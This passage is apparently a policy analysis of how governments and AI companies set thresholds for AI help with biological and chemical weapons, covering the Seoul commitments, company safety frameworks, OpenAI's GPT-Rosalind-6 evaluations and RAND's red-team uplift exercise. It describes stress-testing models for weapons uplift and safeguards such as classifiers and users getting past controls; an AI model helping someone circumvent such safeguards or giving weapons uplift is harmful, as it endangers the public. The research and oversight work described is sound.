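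"Meaningfully" is the hardest word to apply. It presumably requires some uplift, but the ministers did not say how much, for whom, or compared with what. Some of OpenAI's testers saved several hours of research on weapons questions by using GPT-4. Two governments could read the sentence correctly and still disagree about whether that saving is meaningful. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* complained that the statement as a whole "lacked specificity". The ministers also did not define "frontier AI", so it is unclear whether a specialised biological model counts.

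The next sentence refers to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and human rights law. This partly brings states back into scope, because the two conventions prohibit states' own weapons programmes. But the ministers only affirmed "the continuing importance of acting consistently" with these instruments, "in accordance with each state's obligations". A government outside one of the conventions took on no new obligations, and no government accepted a duty specific to AI models.

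Two months earlier, a group of Western and Chinese scientists had proposed a red line for AI. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces it: AI must not "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the two conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons. This covers states as well as terrorists, and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. It is also a prohibition, whereas the ministers only described a risk. But "substantially" is no easier to measure than the ministers' "meaningfully".

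### The promise of shared thresholds

The ministers acknowledged that governments had a role in identifying the thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards. They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify these thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit nine months later.

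Governments could therefore have kept this promise without agreeing a single threshold. A set of proposals, discussed and then shelved, would have been enough.

British accounts made the ministers' statement sound firmer. The UK government wrote in its press release that countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers had used "shared" to describe their intentions, not the thresholds. The next day Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, told the House of Commons that countries had "agreed to set thresholds", although he then mentioned proposals for discussion, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Computer Weekly's headline described the governments as setting "red lines".

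The ministers also left open what kind of threshold they had in mind. Schuett and colleagues distinguish four:

- A risk threshold is a probability and severity of harm, such as a yearly chance that a model contributes to an attack that kills more than a given number of people.
- A capability threshold describes what a model can do and which safeguards would then be adequate.
- A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
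- A training compute threshold is an amount of calculation used to train the model, which serves as a rough proxy for its abilities.

For weapons, it matters a great deal whether governments measure risk, capability or compute. Nobody has the data to estimate the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack with any confidence, but testers can try to find out whether a model helps a novice complete a laboratory task. Compute is the easiest to measure but gives a government the least information about the risk from pathogens.

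### From Seoul to Paris

The OECD did the first visible work. In July 2024 it opened its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, citing the Seoul promise and asking how governments or companies could set thresholds and what should happen when a system exceeded one. Forty-five people took part. In September and October, OECD staff and several researchers also surveyed 166 experts. They asked for views on thresholds in general and did not propose a draft threshold for biological or chemical weapons.

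On 20 November the safety institutes held their first network meeting, in San Francisco. The network grew out of the leaders' Statement of Intent. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, its initial members included Kenya, which had not signed the statement, but not Germany or Italy, which had. NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists the institutes' three priorities as AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. Research on AI-generated content attracted more than $11 million in funding.

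The institutes also reported on their first joint test, which examined one of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 405B, for general academic knowledge, invented answers and ability in several languages. Harmless subjects made sense for a trial of methods, but the test did not cover weapons, which ministers had singled out six months earlier. In the same announcement, NIST described a new American taskforce that would test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. Its members were all US agencies, including the departments of defence and energy and the National Security Agency. Governments may be willing to share findings about invented answers long before they share what they know about weapons.

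The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) names no weapon and mentions thresholds only once, as an example of a criterion an assessor might use, although risk assessment was the obvious place for a threshold. Members agreed that assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, but each member would "retain flexibility" over how it carried out and applied its assessments.

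The following day AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, opened a conference for about 100 people on the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. In the call for papers, included in the UK AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, the organisers asked, "Who should set thresholds and why?" Ministers had partly answered this in May, when they acknowledged a role for governments.

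AISI and the OECD held a session on thresholds in Paris on 7 February 2025, just before the main summit. OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* described an ongoing conversation about whether thresholds could be useful, and listed the ministers' "ambition" as one contribution to it. Speakers came from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation fields. Afterwards the organisers invited further research on how to measure thresholds, how to build consensus and what to do when a model crosses one. The governments' Paris statement, issued within days of the session, set no threshold.

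Governments have never agreed a shared threshold for severe risk from AI, including from biological and chemical weapons. The nearest equivalent is in EU law, which places extra duties on companies in all 27 member states if their general-purpose models are trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold measures the size of the training run, not how much a model could help with a weapon.

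In September 2026, 22 political leaders called on the UN to consider a body that could set standards and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. Neither the United States nor China signed. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their Washington summit that month without a formal AI agreement, though the two governments did plan a channel for reporting incidents. The Tribune pointed out that such a hotline is of limited use without a threshold, because nobody knows when to call.

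### The case against government thresholds, and the replies

Some of the resistance to thresholds was technical. American aviation regulators can require that the chance of a catastrophic failure stay below one in a billion per flight-hour because aircraft have a long record of flights and faults. Participants at the Paris session, described in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, said that frontier models are new, keep changing and have many uses, and that there is little data on past incidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

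The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, had proposed a way round the problem before the summit. Its *AI risk thresholds* recommended that governments start with rough descriptions of dangerous capabilities, including help with making biological agents, and replace these with measurements as the science improved. Regulators in radiology and food safety had relied on expert consensus when data were scarce. This approach seems right for weapons, because the alternative is to wait for data from an attack. But a rough threshold only postpones the argument over "meaningfully", because somebody still has to decide whether a particular test result crosses the threshold.

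Experts were also wary of leaving that decision to governments. Schuett and colleagues asked participants to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and others | 1.08 |

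The experts were much more opposed to companies acting alone than to governments doing so. They also strongly agreed that thresholds should be enforceable by government authorities (1.46) and that conflicts of interest could distort them (1.54). Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey never asked directly whether thresholds were appropriate and that its questions may have implied they were, which weakens it as evidence for thresholds. Some participants raised doubts about thresholds anyway.

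People at the Paris session warned that a precise number can hide a value judgement about how safe is safe enough. This is true, but it is at least as much a reason for governments to set the number as a reason against it. An elected government has a better claim to decide how much risk the public should bear than the company that wants to sell the model.

Rival governments may also be unable to agree on anything specific. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, describes sharp differences over what makes AI dangerous, particularly between richer and poorer countries. The Seoul signatories are a partial counterexample, since Rwanda, Indonesia and the United States all accepted the sentence on weapons, but it was so general that it required nothing of them. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI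 and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

Computer Weekly reported that Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, called international agreement on red lines "vital" when the companies made their commitments at Seoul. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that clear triggers for action must be in place before a crisis. One government could adopt such triggers by itself, which would avoid the problem Lewis raises. But it could not apply them to a developer in another country, and once that developer releases an open model, people anywhere can download it.

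## The Seoul company commitments and thresholds for biological risk

On 21 May 2024, the day before ministers in Seoul named chemical and biological weapons as a risk, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Each company undertook to decide how much risk from its models would be too much and to publish its decision in a safety framework before the French summit in February 2025. Governments never agreed a threshold for AI help with biological weapons, so the thresholds in use are those the companies set themselves.

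### Four steps and a deadline

The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs, which appear in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held in an archive of AI policy documents. The first four describe a procedure for each company to follow:

1. Assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, taking its safeguards into account.
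2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and monitor how close a model is to them.
3. Explain how safeguards will keep the risk within those thresholds.
4. State in advance what happens if a model reaches a threshold. The company may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is low enough. "In the extreme", if no safeguard would achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

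In the other four commitments, the companies promised to keep improving these methods, assign staff and resources to them, be open about how they applied them, and explain what role outsiders played.

A threshold could describe a model's abilities, an estimate of risk or the state of the safeguards, provided someone could check whether a model had crossed it. The companies said they would take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". Michelle Donelan, quoted by Computer Weekly, described the thresholds as "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their model". Her description is accurate if "risk" means the risk that remains after safeguards, but a company that defines its threshold by capability can release a model that has passed it if it considers the safeguards good enough.

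The commitments do not mention weapons of any kind, including biological or chemical ones. They refer only to "severe risks", which they do not define. The closest they come is saying that thresholds should align with international agreements to which a company's home government is a party, which would normally include the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the companies had no common, precise definition of the thresholds.

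Each company could therefore choose which risks to cover, and most chose the same ones. Of the 12 frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, 11 cover biological weapons in some form. The exception, from the Canadian company Cohere, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. The Seoul text gives no grounds for rejecting that choice, though it is debatable whether these are the severe risks the governments had in mind.

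### Who signed and who published

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. The UK government last added new names to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

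METR keeps a list of the frameworks. Copies from March and December 2025 show which companies had published one soon after the deadline and which had by the end of the year.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Listed by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Added by December 2025 | NVIDIA |
| Published something related | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
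| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The March copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed no policy for NVIDIA, so the company missed the deadline by at least a month. xAI had only a draft by then, though the December copy lists a finished version. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 2026, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either, but they are not among the 20 signatories.

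The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, applied a stricter test nine days after the Paris summit opened. It checked the original 16 companies against every part of the Seoul commitments and found that ten fell short. METR's March list includes ten of the 16, compared with the six that satisfied the Midas Project, because METR recorded whether a framework existed, while the Midas Project assessed its contents. Meta and xAI had both published documents but still fell short. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

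The companies that missed the deadline faced only some bad publicity, because the commitments contain no penalty. Mistral's absence matters more than the company's size suggests, because it releases open models, which it cannot recall. It would therefore have to decide before release whether a model was too dangerous.

### Seven definitions of a dangerous model

METR quoted the thresholds of the largest Western developers as they stood in December 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its own.

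| Company | Who receives help | How much help | Possible result | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background; at a higher threshold, moderately resourced state programmes | "Significantly help"; "substantially uplift" | A usable CBRN weapon; faster or novel weapons development | A set of safeguards called ASL-3; stronger ones at the higher threshold |
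| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training ("high"); experts ("critical") | "Meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021 ("high") | A known biological or chemical threat; a highly dangerous new one | Safeguards before release; at "critical", during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to raise expected harm above a baseline without generative AI | CBRN harm "at severe scale" | Mitigation; it may halt release or development |
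| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills; skilled, well-resourced groups | Would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario ("critical") | Known weapons of medium impact; high-impact or novel biological weapons | Stop development if a critical risk cannot be mitigated |
| Microsoft | Medium-skilled people or experts ("high"); low-skilled people or experts ("critical") | "Meaningful uplift", or much lower barriers for the low-skilled | A known CBRN threat for the less skilled, a novel one for experts | Safeguards and release decisions that depend on the level |
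| Amazon | Non-experts | "Material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools | Reliable production and use of a CBRN weapon | Safeguards; it may halt release |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions |

Most of these definitions depend on an adjective or adverb, as the ministers' statement depended on "meaningfully". They also compare the model with different things, which could change the outcome of a test. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Amazon uses whatever else is available, and gives internet search as an example. If "existing tools" includes rival chatbots, Amazon's baseline rises every time a competitor releases a better one. A new model could then be as dangerous as the last one but stay below the threshold because it adds nothing to what people can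 already do, a problem that a fixed date avoids.

xAI's threshold is the only one with a number in it, and it measures refusals. A model could know a great deal about weapons and still pass, which is reasonable if the refusals hold. But a model just under the limit would answer nearly 50 of every 1,000 restricted questions. xAI developed the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for internal use, so outsiders cannot easily check the result either.

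METR also found that nine of the 12 frameworks contained conditions for halting a release and eight contained conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no conditions for halting development, although all four companies had promised at Seoul not to develop a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds.

Anthropic's higher threshold covered help to state programmes, whereas the ministers' statement referred only to non-state actors.

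### How far Seoul produced the thresholds

Three of the seven companies already had thresholds when they signed the Seoul commitments, so the commitments cannot have forced them to set thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* already tracked CBRN as one of four risk categories. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* has a copy of METR's list from March 2026, which dates Google DeepMind's first framework to May 2024. The company published the framework four days before the summit and may well have had the meeting in mind.

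The case that the Seoul deadline prompted the frameworks is much stronger for the other four companies. Meta published its first framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and Microsoft published its first on 8 February, two days before the summit. Amazon's framework and xAI's draft were on METR's list by March. All four companies had gone without a framework since Anthropic published the first one, then produced theirs at about the same time, and the Seoul deadline is the obvious explanation.

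The deadline probably had less influence on what the companies wrote. The Seoul text didn't mention weapons, so Microsoft's decision to measure how much a model helps a medium-skilled person with a known CBRN threat could not have come from it. Microsoft's four levels, from low to critical, are the ones its partner OpenAI had used in 2023. The Seoul commitments seem to have spread a practice that a few companies had invented and led others to adopt it sooner than they would have done, though they did not have this effect on the six missing companies.

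Legislation had more influence on later revisions. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

### The precautions of 2025

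Anthropic's first policy relied on specified tests to show whether a model had reached a threshold. From October 2024, staff instead had to make the case that a model was still far enough from the threshold, and if they couldn't, the model needed stronger safeguards. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that was far enough from the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the safeguards for that level were in place.

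On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. Under its policy, it was sufficient grounds that Anthropic could no longer rule out the model significantly helping someone with a basic technical background to make a CBRN weapon, though it had not concluded that the model could do so.

OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the system as "high" in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to METR, OpenAI had rated two earlier models "medium" and had described a version of its deep research tool without safeguards as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

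The two decisions are evidence that the companies' tests were no longer reassuring, which is weaker than evidence of uplift. They also show that a threshold can lead to action. But in both cases the company had the safeguards ready and released the model, so neither decision shows whether it would have withheld a model without them.

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) combines measures against misuse with measures against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic planned to use separate AI systems, called classifiers, to check users' questions and the model's answers as it produces them. Other systems review conversations afterwards, and staff respond when someone finds a way past the controls. Vetted users can get some restrictions lifted for legitimate work. To protect the weights, Anthropic planned many controls, including requiring more than one person to approve access.

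Anthropic also narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the list of people its security measures had to stop, where previously it had excluded only those working for a state. It argued that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the restrictions, and that a handful of employees able to steal the model made little difference. That is plausible for a threshold about novices, but changing a standard a week before having to meet it invites suspicion.

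### GPT-Rosalind-6, from test to safeguard

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, on 30 October 2026. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI changed only what the model would answer and who could use it.

One test was a set of questions about biological risk that OpenAI had developed with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of them and answered 78.3% correctly. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. Since the two models have identical weights, the difference in correct answers probably reflects refusals more than knowledge.

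OpenAI therefore calculated another score, counting each refusal as a correct answer. This is the prudent way to estimate a model's capabilities, because a refusal may hide knowledge that a determined user could still extract. The adjustment raised the score to 85.0%, above the indicative threshold of 80% for a "high" rating, which the unadjusted score had not reached. With the same adjustment, the model passed the "high" threshold on three of the four evaluations that had one, and OpenAI kept its rating for biological and chemical risk at "high", one level below "critical". OpenAI treats the model as "critical" in cybersecurity, as it does Astra.

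Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model with a "high" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards to use. For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI kept the refusals for requests to make biological weapons and restricted access:

- An organisation has to show a legitimate life-sciences mission, a credible use and adequate control over its own users.
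- Organisations outside government also go through business verification and compliance checks.
- Government bodies have a separate route, limited to approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.
- Customers have to get a qualified person to review the results before using them in experiments, publications or important decisions.

The rating required OpenAI to have strong safeguards but did not specify which ones. OpenAI let this model answer more requests but gave fewer people access to it, whereas Astra refuses more requests and is more widely available. Both approaches may be sensible, but no one could have predicted either from the rating alone.

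OpenAI ran and graded most of these tests itself, and acknowledged that they measure particular skills and don't fully examine a model's capacity for harm. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological evaluations, including laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and predictions about proteins. On the same day, OpenAI lowered Astra's result on a SecureBio test from 61.6% to 59.2% as a correction. Astra had web search during the test, while the comparison models did not. The correction is small, but a difference of that size could change the rating of a model near a threshold.

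### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced its whole policy on 24 February 2026. It had previously promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. In the new policy, it separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not promise to follow the industry-wide measures alone. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has two thresholds for weapons.

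| | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background | A well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the AI does | Significantly helps them create or obtain a weapon and use it | Replaces a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Scale of harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
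| What Anthropic will do | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | Apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use; advise governments on threats |
| What the industry should do | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more dangerous | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much tighter security |

Anthropic's rewritten policy left the threshold for non-novel weapons almost unchanged. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, which co-hosted the 2024 conference on frameworks, counts the ASL-3 safeguards among the commitments that Anthropic keeps whatever its competitors do. The policy changed more for novel weapons. In 2025 Anthropic said that its higher CBRN threshold would require safeguards beyond ASL-3. It now promises only safeguards that match ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, while telling the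 industry that this threshold calls for a higher standard.

Anthropic also made two promises that depend on its rivals. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development or release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. But both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate research, particularly AI research. A model could therefore cross either weapons threshold without triggering any promise to delay. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision to its managers.

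In May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new text requires that a model could substitute for world-leading expertise from design to use. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new wording is easier to picture but seems harder to meet. A model that greatly speeds up a competent team's work without replacing its scarcest expertise might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

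### Objections and the companies' replies

Critics most often complain that the thresholds are too vague to bind anyone. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's "high" threshold for biology does not specify whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The Midas Project found the thresholds vague and incomplete at every company it examined, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk.

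Microsoft anticipated this kind of criticism in its framework, arguing that qualitative thresholds provide "important flexibility" while the science is young. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. They have a point, and xAI shows what can go wrong when a company chooses a number because it is easy to measure. But the companies promised at Seoul that it would be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's 80% mark suggests a compromise in which a company keeps a verbal threshold and publishes the test scores that would normally count as reaching it. Outsiders could then at least see when the company departs from its own guide.

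The companies assess themselves, and *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) found it difficult to determine from their frameworks whether they had kept their commitments. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use in the industry would score 51% on the paper's scale, almost three times the median. Companies could therefore make much of the improvement the paper calls for without new science.

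Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy shows why outside checks matter. The company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin it had promised. It judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but the public had to rely on the company both to find them and to decide how serious they were.

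Anthropic has since added some outside scrutiny. The external reviewers of its risk reports cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish their disagreements with it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request such a review. A separate outside review checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

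OpenAI has kept more of the process inside the company. The Future of Life Institute objected that OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, reported for a Russian technology site that in August 2026 OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team, which had dealt with extreme risks, and divided its work on biological and other threats among several departments. This could spread expertise to the people who build the models, or leave nobody clearly responsible for the work. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI said it now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release. It had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. That is the best evidence so far that OpenAI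 will delay a product for safety, but its new rules followed a cyber incident and are weak evidence of how it would treat a biological risk.

Critics object most strongly to the companies' freedom to change the rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might release a "critical" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The Future of Life Institute judged that by July 2026 these three companies and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

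Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. The institute is therefore not a neutral observer. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, which let each business build in the controls it needs. That may suit a bank or a hospital, but someone who wants a weapon will not add the controls. On the pause pledges, however, the index describes changes that anyone can read in the companies' documents.

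Anthropic argues in its defence that a developer who pauses alone may make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. This is a serious argument about a race to build ever more powerful systems, but it is less convincing for biological weapons. A company that declines to release a dangerous model reduces the number of people who can use one, at least until a rival releases something similar. Anthropic seems to accept some of this, since it kept its weapons safeguards unconditional.

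These revisions break the Seoul commitments less clearly than the critics suggest. A rule that lets a company proceed because a rival has done so is hard to reconcile with the promise not to deploy a model whose risks the company cannot contain. But the companies also wrote that their approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve", provided they explained the changes publicly. A company can therefore change almost any part of its approach and still claim to be keeping the commitments. OpenAI was rewriting its framework again in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the "critical" threshold for cyber-attacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

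California has closed part of this gap. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, as METR's extracts show, though companies still choose their own thresholds. The law defines catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

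OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have also proposed common standards that would require a company to prove its safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open how to enforce the standards and what part governments would play. They wanted to base the levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity figures would be hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity would also reveal very little about biological risk, since GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra have the same weights but OpenAI still gave them different safeguards.

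## The International AI Safety Report: the interim and first full editions

A company that sets a threshold for biological risk needs evidence of how much its model helps people, and very little of that evidence was public in early 2024. Governments had agreed at Bletchley to support an expert review of the science, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues (2024) published an interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues (2025), came out in January, shortly before the Paris summit. An update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), followed in October, and a new edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in February 2026.

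The interim report of May 2024 found no "clear current threat" in biology, but the first full edition, in January 2025, found "growing evidence" that AI was lowering some of the barriers to biological and chemical weapons.

### Who writes it and who comments

Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim edition and 96 to the full one. A writing group, mostly from universities and research institutes, drafts the text with help from senior advisers. Governments take part through an advisory panel. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN each nominated a member, as did the OECD for the full edition. For the interim edition, the panel helped set the scope and later commented on the complete draft. Some of its members are officials, including one from the US Department of Commerce. China nominated Yi Zeng, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, so it could take part in the review even though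 it did not join the Seoul ministers' statement on weapons.

The panel comments on the text, but the writers decide what it says. Bengio wrote in both editions that the British government had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence". He has ultimate responsibility for the text, though a disclaimer says that it doesn't represent his views or those of any other contributor or government. Britain is still more closely connected to the work than other countries are, since AISI provides part of the secretariat and the Crown holds the copyright. The interim edition was calmer than Sunak's speech, so Britain does not seem to have used this connection to make the section on weapons more alarming.

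Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft commented on the full edition too. The list of reviewers does not include OpenAI, whose test results did most to change the section on weapons.

Bengio and colleagues say they recommend no specific policies and aim to supply the science on which governments can base their own. They do not explain the choice further, but it probably helps keep 30 governments with very different views on regulation behind one document. Each section of the full edition ends with the difficulties policymakers face. For weapons, these include where to set the threshold for stricter oversight and how to take account of classified research on threats. The writers worked from published research, so readers can check their sources, which they could not do with the intelligence behind the UK's Annex B. But the writers also lacked whatever governments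 keep secret about plots and weapons programmes.

### Two trials against the internet

In January 2024 two organisations published trials comparing people who used a language model with people who had only the internet. The 2023 classroom exercise had not included this comparison.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran a red-team exercise in which 12 teams of three played the part of attackers and planned a biological attack on paper. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) describe the exercise in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. The researchers wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and assigned three teams to each. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, either "A" or "B", which the researchers did not name. Both models dated from the summer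 of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task.

Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers multiplied each plan's biological score by its operational score and took the square root. This gives a plan that is strong in only one respect a lower score than a simple average would. A plan with a 4 and a 9 gets 6.0 instead of 6.5.

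| Teams | Number | Average score out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 |
| Extra teams with little experience of biology or language models, each with a model | 2 | 1.69 |
| Extra team very experienced with language models, with model B | 1 | 5.24 |

Among the 12 main teams, those with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those without. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was a sound basis for an attack. RAND concluded that existing models "did not measurably change the risk".

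A model could have given modest help without measurably changing the results. Mouton and colleagues estimated that their exercise could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting one of 0.22 would have required ten times the sample. Model A also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web, so the result is weak evidence of what a model without safeguards could do. The exercise included no laboratory work. The researchers wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", and DailyAI quoted Mouton as saying that later models might close the gap in knowledge.

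The extra teams' results are the hardest to interpret. The two inexperienced teams, which most resembled the novices in the British government's warnings, had a model and came last and third from last. But no equally inexperienced team worked without one, so the exercise cannot show whether the model helped them. The team with the highest score knew a lot about language models and little about biology, and it seems to have succeeded mainly by reading scientific papers carefully. Its plan was also not included in the assessors' final discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the team behind one of the main teams.

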